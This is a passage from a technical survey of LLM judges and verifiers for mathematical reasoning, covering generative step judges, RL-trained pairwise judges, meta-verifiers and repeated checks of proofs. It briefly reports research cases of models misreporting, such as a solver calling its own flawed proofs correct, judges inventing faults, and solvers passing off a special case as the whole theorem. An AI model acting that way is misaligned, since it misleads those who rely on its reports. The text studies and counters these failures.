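where $B$ is the Beta function. A confident prediction far from the observed share costs a great deal, and a vague one costs less. The spread of the prediction is $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)/(\kappa+1)}$. For a score of 0.75, that is 0.22 when $\kappa$ is 3 and 0.06 when $\kappa$ is 47.

The group tested the judge on mathematics problems with images, using it to choose among 16 solutions and marking down those with many uncertain steps. Across four base models, average accuracy was 1.29 to 3.37 points higher than with a standard step judge trained on the same counts. The judge's ability to find wrong steps barely changed.

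Reliability estimates can also save computation. Li and colleagues generated solutions in small batches and stopped once the top solution's lead exceeded the uncertainty in the scores. Otherwise, they cut a competing solution at a doubtful step and sampled new endings from there. Compared with always generating 16 solutions, this used 17% to 34% fewer tokens and raised accuracy on all four benchmarks. A rough uncertainty estimate computed from a standard judge's scores gave lower accuracy in every comparison.

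But the estimate measures only the chance of reaching the right answer. After B's subtraction, nearly all 16 continuations would end in £8, and the judge would learn to confidently give that step a high score.

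## Judges that reason before they give a verdict

A score-only judge reads solution B and returns a number at once, with no chance to work out whether the subtraction makes sense. A *generative judge* first writes an analysis, much as a solver writes a reasoning trace, and then gives its verdict in words. Because the verdict comes last, the judge can base it on the whole analysis.

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained an early judge of this kind in *Generative Verifiers*. They used the ordinary next-token loss and trained the model to judge and solve problems together. Using the judge to choose among candidate solutions raised accuracy on GSM8K from 73% to 93.4%. It also did better than score-only classifiers and judges trained with DPO, such as V-STaR's.

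### One judgement of solution B

Suppose a generative judge has to mark each step of B, which divides twelve pens into four groups and then computes 12 − 4 = 8. A good analysis might read:

> Twelve pens make four groups of three, so step 1 is right. Step 2 subtracts four groups from twelve pens, which does not give an amount of money, and the working never uses the price of £2. The correct price is 4 × 2 = £8, so the final answer is right by coincidence. Step 2 is incorrect.

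The same judge may write a worse analysis on another attempt. It might calculate the price itself, get £8, see that B also ends in £8, and accept both steps.

Sampling several analyses and combining them reduces the damage from a bad one. The judge can take a majority vote of the verdicts, or average the probabilities it gives to a "yes" verdict:

$$\bar r=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}J(\text{yes}\mid x,y,v_i),\qquad v_i\sim J(\cdot\mid x,y).$$

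Here $J$ is the judge, $x$ the problem, $y$ the solution or step, and $v_i$ one of $M$ sampled analyses. If five analyses of B's subtraction give 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, the average is 0.3 and the vote is four to one against the step. The average keeps more information than the vote, which helps when ranking many solutions.

How much majority voting helps depends on how often a single analysis is right. If each analysis has a 70% chance of being right and their errors are independent, a majority of five is right 84% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 32% of the time, so when a judge usually misses an error, voting makes it miss that error more often. Voting doesn't help a score-only judge, because it gives the same score each time for the same text.

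### Imitation, then reinforcement learning

Training usually has two stages. In the first, the judge learns to imitate analyses from a stronger model. Huang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Think-J*, used only 707 examples. They started with 10,000 pairs of responses in which the better one was known, kept pairs that a judge got wrong at least once in three attempts, and removed near-duplicates and pairs with doubtful labels. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, wrote the analyses.

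In the second stage, the judge writes its own analyses and earns a reward for each one whose verdict matches the label. Suppose the judge compares solution A with the near miss C, and six of eight analyses correctly prefer A. With a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, GRPO gives each of those six an advantage of about +0.58 and each of the two wrong ones about −1.73.

An analysis gets the same +0.58 whether the judge chose A for its neater layout or because it found C's mistake. A judge that relies on layout has the same flaw as solution B, so some newer methods also reward the quality of the analysis.

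The imitation stage is optional and can make the judge worse. Huang and colleagues tested judges on RewardBench, a set of response pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. Reinforcement learning alone raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's score from 68.8% to 80.8%. When the model imitated DeepSeek-R1 before reinforcement learning, its final score was 84.1% if it imitated only the short explanation at the end of R1's output, but 78.7% if it also imitated the long working before it.

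### Making pairs without human preferences

Both stages need pairs in which one response is known to be better. For *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) made 22,000 such pairs without asking people for preferences. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse response is a sampled solution whose answer doesn't match the reference answer. The other 17,000 prompts are requests from chatbot users, most of which have no answer to check. For each of these, a language model wrote a "noisy" variant of the request, and its answer to the variant was used as the worse response to the original.

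In the pens problem, the variant might ask what twelve pens cost at £3 for two. A competent response would reach £18 with fluent, valid working, but would be wrong for the original question. The judge has to read the request closely because it can't tell from style which response is worse. The method assumes that the altered request produces a worse answer, but nobody checks this for each pair.

This procedure does not teach a judge to prefer A over B, and B could even be the preferred response in a pair with C.

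Pairwise judges also tend to change their verdict when the two responses swap places. On a benchmark of tasks with checkable answers, the 8-billion-parameter J1 judge changed its verdict for 36.8% of pairs, even though it had trained on both orders. Rewarding it only when it was right in both orders reduced this to 28.7% and raised the share of pairs it got right in both orders from 39.1% to 43.9%.

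Whitehouse and colleagues trained another version to score each response separately, with a reward when the better response got the higher score. The order of the responses cannot affect this judge's scores, although it can give ties, and it ranked 53.8% of pairs correctly. At 70 billion parameters the gap was smaller, 65.0% against 61.2%. These results qualify the earlier evidence that models compare more reliably than they score, because that advantage can disappear when the judge has to be right in both orders.

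Reinforcement learning on these pairs also improved the judge more than DPO did. The untrained model scored 65.7% on the checkable tasks. An earlier project's 70-billion-parameter judge, trained on the same data with DPO, scored 70.2%, and J1 scored 72.9%.

The group tried giving wrong verdicts a negative reward instead of zero, and saw no overall benefit. This is because GRPO computes the same advantages from rewards of 1 and −1 as from rewards of 1 and 0, so it already penalises wrong verdicts when their reward is zero.

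### Building good and bad analyses

DPO needs a good and a bad analysis of the same pair of responses, and preference datasets contain neither. Huang and colleagues generate both with a second model, the critic. They train it on the same 707 examples as the judge, but they give it the verdict before it writes the analysis, so it learns to argue for whatever verdict it is given.

The judge then analyses a new pair. If its verdict is right, the critic writes an analysis that argues for the wrong one, and this becomes the negative example. If the judge's verdict is wrong, the critic writes a positive example that argues for the right one. The judge trains on both with the loss

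$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\pi_\theta(v_w\mid x)+\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(v_w)-\beta\log\rho(v_l)\big)\Big],$$

where $x$ is now the request with its two responses, $v_w$ is the good analysis, $v_l$ is the bad one, and $\rho$ is the probability ratio from the DPO formula. The second term is the DPO loss. The first is ordinary imitation of the good analysis, which discourages training from lowering the probability of both texts. Without it, the RewardBench score fell from 83.2% to 81.2% for the Llama judge and from 83.3% to 82.5% for one built on Qwen2.5-7B. Replacing the critic with repeated sampling from the judge cost about as much, 2.0 and 1.6 points.

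The negative examples therefore include both bad solutions, such as C, and bad judgements, such as an analysis that approves of C or rejects A. When trained only to imitate good analyses, the Llama judge scored 74.8% and the Qwen judge 79.8%, well below their results with the combined loss. Training with GRPO gave slightly better results than the combined loss, at 84.1% for Llama and 85.3% for Qwen.

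The critic's analyses have the same weakness as the traces that STaR produces from hints. A model that is given the verdict first can write a plausible argument for it without finding the real reason.

### Where imitation helps least

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, examined whether imitation works equally well on all kinds of questions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 100,000 judgements by GPT-4 and tested it on five categories of everyday requests that people had judged. They also had each test item rated from 1 to 10 for how much reasoning it took to judge, and counted items rated 5 or more as needing reasoning. They then trained JudgeLRM from the same starting model using only reinforcement learning.

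| Category | Items needing reasoning (%) | F1 before training | F1 after imitation | F1 of JudgeLRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office software | 6.7 | 59.7 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Social and professional networks | 11.5 | 50.1 | 58.4 | 60.2 |
| Search and information | 18.5 | 44.1 | 58.1 | 60.4 |
| Daily life | 24.2 | 57.2 | 60.8 | 65.0 |
| Entertainment and media | 28.7 | 57.0 | 62.5 | 67.0 |

Across the five categories, the gain from imitation fell by 0.41 points for each additional percentage point of items needing reasoning. This linear fit explains about half of the variation between categories ($R^2=0.53$), but with so few categories, chance alone would produce a fit this good about one time in six. The advantage of reinforcement learning over imitation grew by 0.2 points per percentage point, with a much closer fit ($R^2=0.95$).

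The reasoning ratings are doubtful. One published example rates a cubic equation 3 out of 10, with the false explanation that $x=2$ solves it. No category is devoted to mathematics, so the result is better evidence for using reinforcement learning to train judges in general than for how well imitation works on hard proofs or competition problems.

### Judges that run code

A judge that works only in words can miscount or miscalculate. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces TIR-Judge, a model trained to write short programs, run them and continue its analysis from the output. It can do this up to three times per judgement. In one test, a user wants a letter all in capitals with at least 40 uses of the letter O. TIR-Judge's program counted 58 in the first response and 60 in the second, but found lower-case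 text in the second, so the judge chose the first. The untrained model, without code, counted 23 and 20, yet chose the second because it supposedly had more.

The judge gets full reward only if its verdict is right, its format is valid and its code runs without errors. A right verdict with faulty code gets a tenth of that. On chat and safety questions, full reward also requires the judge not to run code, which teaches it when code doesn't help.

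TIR-Judge beat strong judges that reason only in text by up to 6.4% when scoring single answers and up to 7.7% when comparing pairs. On the same kind of checkable tasks that J1 used, giving code to the untrained 8-billion-parameter model barely changed its pairwise accuracy (65.5% to 65.7%) and lowered its accuracy on single answers (61.1% to 56.7%). After reinforcement learning, these accuracies rose to 75.7% and 70.3%. A judge that Xu and colleagues trained on the same data without code was less accurate on reasoning and on following precise instructions, but slightly better on chat and safety.

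One version of the judge first imitated about 10,000 judgements by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model. The other had no teacher, and alternated between reinforcement learning and imitating the shortest correct judgements it had written itself. On the checkable tasks, the version without a teacher scored higher at comparing pairs, by 2.7 points with 8 billion parameters and 5.0 points with 4 billion. A stronger teacher is therefore not essential if the labels are reliable.

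### GenPRM: reasoning and code for every step

*GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied both ideas to judging individual steps. For each step, its judge writes an analysis, writes a program to check the step, reads the program's output and answers yes or no. Its score for the step is the probability of "yes", which it can average over several analyses.

The group labelled the training steps with continuations, but used a new rule. They divided the share of continuations that succeed after a step by the share that succeed before it, and marked the step correct if the ratio was at least 0.8. Suppose 80% of continuations succeed after C's first step and 10% after its bad multiplication. The ratio is 0.125, so the multiplication is marked wrong, though it would probably be marked correct under the older "hard" labelling. The new rule raised F1 on ProcessBench from 73.2 to 75.2.

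It does not help with solution B, whose subtraction still gets a high ratio. Like the Qwen researchers, Zhao and colleagues also keep only the solutions on which a labelling model agrees with the continuations. Their labelling model, QwQ-32B, also writes the training analyses. This filter removed about 51% of the data and left 23,000 examples. The judge gets no example of rejecting a step like B's, because B is removed if QwQ-32B detects the error and stays in with the wrong label if it doesn't.

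GenPRM's results on ProcessBench are still strong. With 7 billion parameters, it reached an F1 of 75.2 using one analysis per step and 80.5 using eight. A judge of the same size, trained on the same data to answer yes or no without reasoning, reached 60.0, and Qwen's 72-billion-parameter score-only judge reached 78.3. Part of the gain over the yes-or-no judge may come from QwQ-32B's analyses, which gave GenPRM much more to learn from than the labels alone.

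Most of the improvement comes from the written analyses. With eight analyses, a judge trained only on code reached 69.6, one trained only on written analyses reached 78.8, and one trained on both reached 80.5. In Solution B, a program that checks 12 − 4 = 8 will confirm it, but only a written analysis can establish that the subtraction has nothing to do with the price.

### Whether longer analyses are better

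*Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) argues that more reasoning might further improve step judges, because a generative judge can be made to continue checking, while a score-only judge does a fixed amount of work.

Several of the results above suggest that longer reasoning does not always make a model a better judge. Think-J did better after imitating short explanations than long ones. When Chen and colleagues gave JudgeLRM a small bonus for analyses of more than 120 tokens, F1 fell from 75.1 to 71.3, although its overall agreement with the human labels did not change. J1's pairwise judges settled at about 500 tokens without any reward for length.

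Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Length Scaling*, tested whether the structure of an analysis matters more than its length. Their judge, Mix-GRM, can write two kinds of analysis. In a *breadth* analysis, it compares the responses on many criteria, such as accuracy, tone and clarity. In a *depth* analysis, it first solves the problem, then uses its solution to judge the responses on a few criteria. The researchers trained separate 8-billion-parameter judges on breadth analyses, depth analyses, ordinary unstructured analyses, and a mixture that used breadth for matters of preference and depth for questions with a correct answer. The table gives average accuracy over five benchmarks.

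| Training analyses | Preference, after imitation | Correctness, after imitation | Preference, after reinforcement learning | Correctness, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | 68.2 | 72.2 | 68.9 | 76.4 |
| Breadth | 69.3 | 70.2 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
| Depth | 65.9 | 72.8 | 71.0 | 77.7 |
| Mixture | 70.0 | 73.5 | 72.6 | 78.7 |

Breadth analyses were longer than depth analyses, averaging 824 tokens against 702, but were 6.2 points worse on correctness after reinforcement learning. In one chemistry question, the breadth analysis favored a wrong response because that response covered more of the options, while the depth analysis worked out the reaction and found the error. After imitation, the mixed judge used the intended structure on 73% of test items. Reinforcement learning raised this to 95%, although the reward depended only on the verdict.

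Length still has some value, since breadth analyses improved as the group merged more samples into them, from one to four. But keeping only the ten most common criteria worked better than keeping all, so the additions helped only when they were relevant. The experiment compared analyses of similar length and doesn't show whether a depth analysis several times longer would do better. Solving the problem first would not expose the error in solution B unless the judge then checked the steps, because the judge's own answer would also be £8.

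### What the extra computation buys

Generative judges need more computation than score-only judges because they produce text one token at a time, while a score-only judge reads a solution in a single pass. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) measured the difference on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems. Checking 32 solutions once with Heimdall, a reasoning judge, took over 50% more computation than writing the solutions, and nearly 76 times as much as checking them with a score-only judge. Heimdall has 32 billion parameters and the score-only judge has 1.5 billion, so model size accounts for much of that ratio.

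Picking the solution that the low-compute judge scored highest gave 60.8% accuracy, below the 66.6% from a majority vote among the 32 answers. Adding up the judge's scores for each distinct answer and choosing the answer with the highest total gave 68.8%. This took only 2% more computation than writing the solutions alone.

With equal compute budgets, combining a score-only judge with voting beat Heimdall by up to 15.3 percentage points, even though Heimdall's method also took account of how common each answer was. The score-only judge used less compute, which left more for sampling solutions, and a judge can only pick a correct answer if the solver has written one. Beyond a budget equivalent to sampling about 35 solutions, extra samples helped less, and Heimdall did better than the score-only method if it checked each solution twice.

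Repeated judging also has diminishing returns. With 32 analyses per pair instead of one, the 70-billion-parameter J1 judge improved from 72.9% to 73.7% on checkable tasks, and the 8-billion-parameter one from 59.2% to 61.9%. GenPRM gained more from its eight analyses, mainly on hard problems. The 7-billion-parameter version's F1 rose by 7.0 points on olympiad problems and 2.3 on grade-school problems, where the smallest version got slightly worse.

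Reasoning doesn't always make a judge more accurate, either. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, a score-only judge built on Llama 3 scored 91.8%, while Think-J, with the same base model and preference data, scored 77.8%. With Qwen2.5 as the base, the score-only judge scored 61.4% and Think-J scored 80.4%. Think-J was more robust to poor training labels. On the noisiest data, the score-only judge did worse than random guessing.

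A written analysis can also help the solver correct its work, because it can show what is wrong with a step, while a score alone can only show which step to look at. When Zhao and colleagues gave solvers GenPRM's comments on the steps it had rejected, average accuracy rose from 45.7% to 51.5% over three rounds of revision.

Scoring and voting is an alternative that takes less compute, but it works only when solutions end in short answers that a program can group, so it can't be used for proofs.

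## Judging proofs, and checking the judge's reasons

A proof has no final answer to check, so training a solver to write proofs usually requires a judge that can assess the reasoning. If the judge is rewarded only for matching human verdicts, it can learn to reach the right verdict for a bad reason.

### Right verdicts with invented faults

Suppose a solver has to prove that the sum of any two odd numbers is even. It writes:

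> Let the numbers be 2k + 1 and 2k + 1. Their sum is 4k + 2 = 2(2k + 1), which is even.

The algebra is correct, but the proof uses the same *k* for both numbers, which makes them equal. It covers 3 + 3 but not 3 + 5, so an expert would reject it.

A judge might reject the proof because of the repeated *k*. On another attempt, it might reject the proof because "4k + 2 is odd when k is odd", which is false. A reward based only on the verdict reinforces both analyses equally.

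*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models reject flawed proofs for the wrong reasons. Experts marked the errors in 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, and eleven models then judged the proofs. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs. When a rejection counted only if its reasons agreed with the experts', the figure fell to 55.1%. The average drop across the eleven models was 12.3 percentage points.

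Judges that compare two responses have the same problem. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right response but gave a flawed critique 26% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 34% of the time. Correct answers with flawed reasoning were very rare when models solved mathematics problems. One likely reason is that a guess between two responses is right half the time, while a numerical answer is hard to guess.

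### Measuring whether the reasons agree

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) proposed *rationale consistency*, the share of human reasons that a judge also gives. They tested it on general conversation, code, science and multilingual requests, not on proofs. Human annotators had already explained why they preferred one of two responses, and GPT-5 split each explanation into separate, concrete reasons.

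The judge lists its five most important reasons before giving a verdict. Another language model then scores each pair of human and judge reasons from 0 (no match, or too vague) to 1 (a full match). Each reason can belong to only one pair, so a single broad complaint cannot match several human reasons. Over $N$ items, the measure is

$$\text{RC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|H_k|}\max_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}s_{ij},$$

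where $H_k$ is the set of human reasons for item $k$, $s_{ij}$ is the score for human reason $i$ and judge reason $j$, and $\pi$ is a one-to-one pairing.

In one item, a user asks for advertisements with a 100-character limit. The human annotator preferred the second response and listed three faults in the first and one in the second. OpenAI's o3 noticed that the first response broke the limit and left out the product's name. It matched three of the annotator's four points, for a score of 0.75. The smaller o3-mini chose the second response because it was labelled "Under 100 Characters" and used emoji, reasons that matched none of the annotator's points. Over the whole test, the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

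The best of the 19 models scored only about 0.4. Part of the shortfall comes from the measure itself, because models get no credit for finding a real fault that the annotator didn't mention.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training on verdicts alone made the judge's reasons worse. Rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21, and the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. When the researchers multiplied the verdict reward by a reward for matching human reasons, consistency rose to 0.37 and one-sided praise almost disappeared. Average accuracy on two benchmarks was 84.6%, compared with 80.3% for a 30-billion-parameter judge trained on verdicts alone.

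The improvement did not transfer well to creative writing, where consistency rose only from 0.24 to 0.25. Rewarding the reasons alone also failed because the judge began giving verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

### DeepSeekMath-V2: a second judge for the analysis

Comparing a judge's reasons with human ones requires people to write reasons for every training example. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) instead trained a second judge to check the first judge's reasons.

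The 17,503 problems came from contests on the Art of Problem Solving website, with preference given to olympiads and recent problems that ask for a proof. A DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds. Mathematical experts then scored a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or missing details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or gap got 0.

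The first judge reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults and predicts the score. Its reward for the prediction is

$$R_{\text{score}}=1-|s'-s|,$$

where $s'$ is the predicted score and $s$ is the expert score. If it predicts 0.5 for a proof that deserves 0, it gets half the reward. A format reward, $R_{\text{format}}$, is 1 if the output follows the required layout and 0 otherwise.

With these two rewards, the judge could still earn full marks on a flawed proof by inventing a fault. The experts therefore scored a set of the judge's analyses, again with 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the reported faults existed and justified the predicted score. The group trained the second judge, which they call a meta-verifier, to predict these marks. They then continued training the first judge with the product

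$$R=R_{\text{format}}\cdot R_{\text{score}}\cdot R_{\text{meta}},$$

where $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the second judge's mark for the analysis.

On the odd-number proof, an analysis that finds the repeated *k* and gives a score of 0 earns a reward of 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. An analysis that gives the same score but invents a fault, "4k + 2 is odd", should earn 1 × 1 × 0 = 0. If the rewards were added instead of multiplied, the second analysis would still earn something for its correct score.

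Multiplying the rewards for the verdict and the explanation may not be the best choice everywhere. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026), which trains judges of images in a similar way, reports substantially better results from separate training objectives for the two. Its judge marks faults by drawing boxes on the image.

On held-out proofs, the average quality of the judge's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before. This suggests that the original judge had been giving some correct scores for bad reasons. But the second judge produced these quality ratings, and the first judge was trained to increase them, so part of the rise may come from learning what the second judge accepts.

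#### Training the solver and labelling new proofs

Shao and colleagues used the judge to train a solver. At first, when they asked the solver to assess its own proof, it tended to call the proof correct even when the judge could easily find a flaw. They therefore rewarded it for the proof and for an honest self-assessment:

$$R_{\text{solver}}=R_{\text{format}}\,\big(0.76\,R_{\text{proof}}+0.24\,R_{\text{self}}\big).$$

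$R_{\text{proof}}$ is the judge's score for the proof. $R_{\text{self}}$ is the accuracy of the solver's own score multiplied by the quality of its analysis. A correct proof that the solver recognises as correct earns 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the solver admits and explains the fault, and 0 if the solver claims the proof is correct.

As the solver improves, its errors become harder to find, and the judge needs new training examples. The group labelled these automatically:

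1. The judge writes several independent analyses of a new proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the second judge checks several times whether the fault is real. The analysis is valid if most of these checks confirm it.
3. If enough valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, that score becomes the label.
4. If no analysis contains a fault that survives checking, the label is 1. The remaining unclear cases go to experts or are thrown away.

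This procedure relies on the observations that running more analyses makes finding a real fault more likely, and that checking a reported fault is easier than finding one. It replaced all human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement. Its weakness is that if every analysis misses a fault, the proof gets a label of 1, which teaches the judge to accept that fault.

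#### Which results the system graded itself

Some of DeepSeekMath-V2's published results come from its own judge. The judge ranked the system's proofs above those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems. Its scores were also used to measure the gains from letting the solver revise its proofs of problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The solver was trained to score well with this judge, so these results may overstate its performance.

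The contest results are stronger evidence because human experts graded them. The system fully solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO, for 83.3% of the points. At the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four of six and got partial credit on another, for 73.8%. Both are gold-medal scores. On the 2024 Putnam, a North American undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human entrant.

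These scores required a lot of computation. For each problem, the model began with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each one, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. The contest results show that the system works as a whole, but not how much the second judge contributed.

### Accepting a proof only if every check passes

DeepSeekMath-V2 stopped revising a proof once it passed all 64 checks. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of rule on its own. Under *pessimistic verification*, the judge checks a proof several times and rejects it if any check fails.

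Suppose each check has a 30% chance of catching the flaw in a proof, and the checks are independent. The proof survives eight checks with probability

$$0.7^8\approx 0.06.$$

A majority vote does much worse. At least five of the eight checks would have to reject the proof. That happens about 6% of the time, so about 94% of such proofs would be accepted. This fits the group's finding that majority voting barely helped in judging olympiad proofs.

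The stricter rule also rejects more sound proofs. If each check wrongly objects to a sound proof 2% of the time, the share lost after eight independent checks is

$$1-0.98^8\approx 0.15.$$

Huang and colleagues got the best results by checking the whole proof first, then its halves, then its quarters, stopping at the first fault. For GPT-5-mini, this raised the share of flawed proofs rejected from about 66% to 82% and lowered the share of sound proofs accepted from 92% to 85%.

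Some of that loss came from errors in the human labels. The group reviewed 20 proofs that GPT-5 had rejected but human graders had labeled correct. Nine had a critical error that the graders had missed, nine had a minor one, and GPT-5's objections to the other two were nonsense. For a smaller Qwen model, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense. The rule is therefore much safer with a judge that rarely raises false objections.

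#### The eight checks in AdvancedMathBench

Kong and colleagues used the rule in their benchmark's judge, which accepts a proof only if all eight checks pass. They built the judge from Intern-S2-Preview, an open model with 35 billion parameters, and tested it on 94 proofs held out from training. *Balanced F1* is the harmonic mean of the two percentages in the middle columns.

| Judge | Sound proofs accepted (%) | Flawed proofs rejected (%) | Balanced F1 |
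|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S2-Preview, untrained | 76.1 | 51.6 | 61.5 |
| Trained with a reward for the verdict only | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.4 |
| Trained with a reward for the reasons too | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.0 |
| With more expert labels on difficult proofs | 56.8 | 79.8 | 66.4 |
| With repaired proofs as positive examples | 81.4 | 77.0 | 79.1 |
| With eight checks that must all pass | 79.4 | 85.0 | 82.1 |
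| GPT-5.5, prompted | 63.2 | 80.0 | 70.6 |

The final judge's F1 of 82.1 is well above GPT-5.5's 70.6, but the eight checks account for only 3 points of the lead. The largest single gain came from adding examples of correct proofs. Most of the difficult proofs that experts had labelled were flawed, and training on them made the judge reject too many proofs. The group therefore had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' corrections, and added about 1,200 repaired proofs that passed a check by other strong models. The smaller differences are uncertain because there are only 94 test proofs, so a single proof moves either score by more than a point.

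#### Checking the objections

A second judge can reduce the number of sound proofs that are wrongly rejected. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), a validator checks each proposed fault against the full solution and is told to treat a wrong rejection as worse than a missed error. It can dismiss a fault as a misreading, or as real but too minor to justify rejection.

Suppose such a validator dismisses 80% of invented faults and 10% of real ones. In the example above, the chance that a check wrongly objects to a sound proof falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the chance that it catches a real flaw falls from 30% to 27%. After eight independent checks, the share of sound proofs rejected drops from 15% to 3%, while the share of flawed proofs accepted rises only from 6% to 8%.

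### Why repeated checks miss the same faults

Real checks are far from independent. In AdvancedMathBench, a single check accepted 81.4% of sound proofs and 23% of flawed ones. If eight checks were independent and equally likely to be right on every proof, only 19% of sound proofs would pass them all, and fewer than one flawed proof in 100,000 would. In fact, 79.4% of sound proofs and 15% of flawed ones passed all eight, because the later checks mostly gave the same verdict as the first.

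One reason is that some flaws are much easier to find than others. Suppose a judge catches half of all flaws 55% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. The average is still 30%, but about 33% of flawed proofs pass all eight checks, compared with 6% if every flaw were caught 30% of the time. Nearly all the flawed proofs that pass have the harder kind of flaw. Sound proofs benefit from a similar effect if the judge's wrong objections keep falling on the same few proofs, because the others pass however many checks it runs.

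Repeated checks also use the same model, with the same gaps in its knowledge. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5 to judge 48 proofs of two hard olympiad problems. Every proof had a critical error, but GPT-5 accepted seven of them. Neither a majority vote over five verdicts nor a reference solution fixed this.

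Using different models as judges helps less than one might expect, because they often fail on the same proofs. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and three Claude models (Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1) to mark the steps of 200 proofs. Each model marked between 72% and 80% of the proofs entirely correctly. If their errors were independent, the expected number of proofs on which all four failed would be less than one, but all four failed on 26. Some of these apparent failures may be errors in the benchmark's labels, which were produced automatically. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a similar pattern on a classification task unrelated to proofs, where nine judges gave about as much information as 2.2 independent ones.

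Asking the model to look for different things works better. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) found that judges often repeat a proof's faulty reasoning and approve it, or fill a gap themselves without reporting it. In the odd-number proof, for example, a judge might silently read the second number as 2m + 1 and accept the argument. One of their prompts makes use of this tendency to fill gaps by telling the model to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

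The group searched for prompts that would together find the errors in 140 flawed proofs. With twelve prompts, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, found the errors in 137, compared with 108 for the strictest prompt alone. But some of these prompts also rejected up to 37% of sound proofs, so requiring all twelve to approve would reject too many. The final version makes twelve calls with a revised set of prompts and accepts a proof if at least eight approve. On one benchmark, it raised the average of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on sound proofs and its accuracy on flawed proofs from 75.5% to 85.2%.

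*QED* (2026), a system for proving open problems, gives another reason to divide the work. When a single checker had to check the problem statement, the citations and the logic, it tended to miss critical issues. Solvers also sometimes changed the problem slightly, for example by proving a special case and presenting it as the whole theorem, as the odd-number proof does. A judge that checks only whether each step follows from the last can accept such a proof.

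### Prompts, strictness and mathematical skill

The wording of the prompt strongly affects how strict a judge is. Mahdavi and colleagues tested a Qwen judge with 30 billion parameters on 204 contest proofs, taking the majority of five verdicts on each. With a general prompt, it accepted almost every sound proof, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were sound. With a strict prompt written for IMO grading, it accepted 87% of the sound proofs, and 58% of the proofs it accepted were sound. Naik and colleagues found that a version of the strict prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 percentage points, because the model rejected too many correct proofs.

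Mahdavi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the Qwen judge on about 3,000 human-labelled proofs, with a reward based only on its verdict. After training, two prompts that had given very different results gave similar ones. With the more lenient prompt, the share of accepted proofs that were sound rose from 23% to 54%, and the judge still accepted 95% of the sound proofs.

A further test suggests that training had mostly made the judge stricter, not better at mathematics. The group took 19 hard problems with numerical answers and collected equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers. With the same prompt, the judge accepted 67% of the right-answer solutions before training and 17% after. The share of accepted solutions that had the right answer rose only from 60% to 63%, which is within the variation between runs.

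Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that the judge learned to notice missing justifications and became better calibrated, meaning that its readiness to accept a proof better matched the labels. Some of the new rejections may have been right, since this test counts solutions like solution B to the pens problem as correct. But if the judge had become much better at finding mathematical errors, a smaller proportion of the solutions it accepted should have had wrong answers.

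This result limits what we can conclude from higher proof-judging accuracy, including the F1 of 82.1 in AdvancedMathBench, which counts only verdicts. The result comes from a fairly small model that trained on noisy labels without any reward for its reasons. Kong and colleagues did reward the reasons, and their judge caught 72.1% of flawed proofs instead of 67.3%, a difference of only a few proofs. DeepSeekMath-V2's contest scores are better evidence that a trained judge can improve mathematical work, because people graded the resulting proofs.

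Models still agree with experts less than experts agree with each other. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), experts planted errors in solutions to olympiad problems, producing 48 solutions with marks from 0 to 7. Two experts gave the same mark 58% of the time and came within one point 85% of the time. On a measure that penalises large disagreements more heavily, the experts agreed with each other more than any of the 20 models tested agreed with them.

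### When a formal checker can replace the judge

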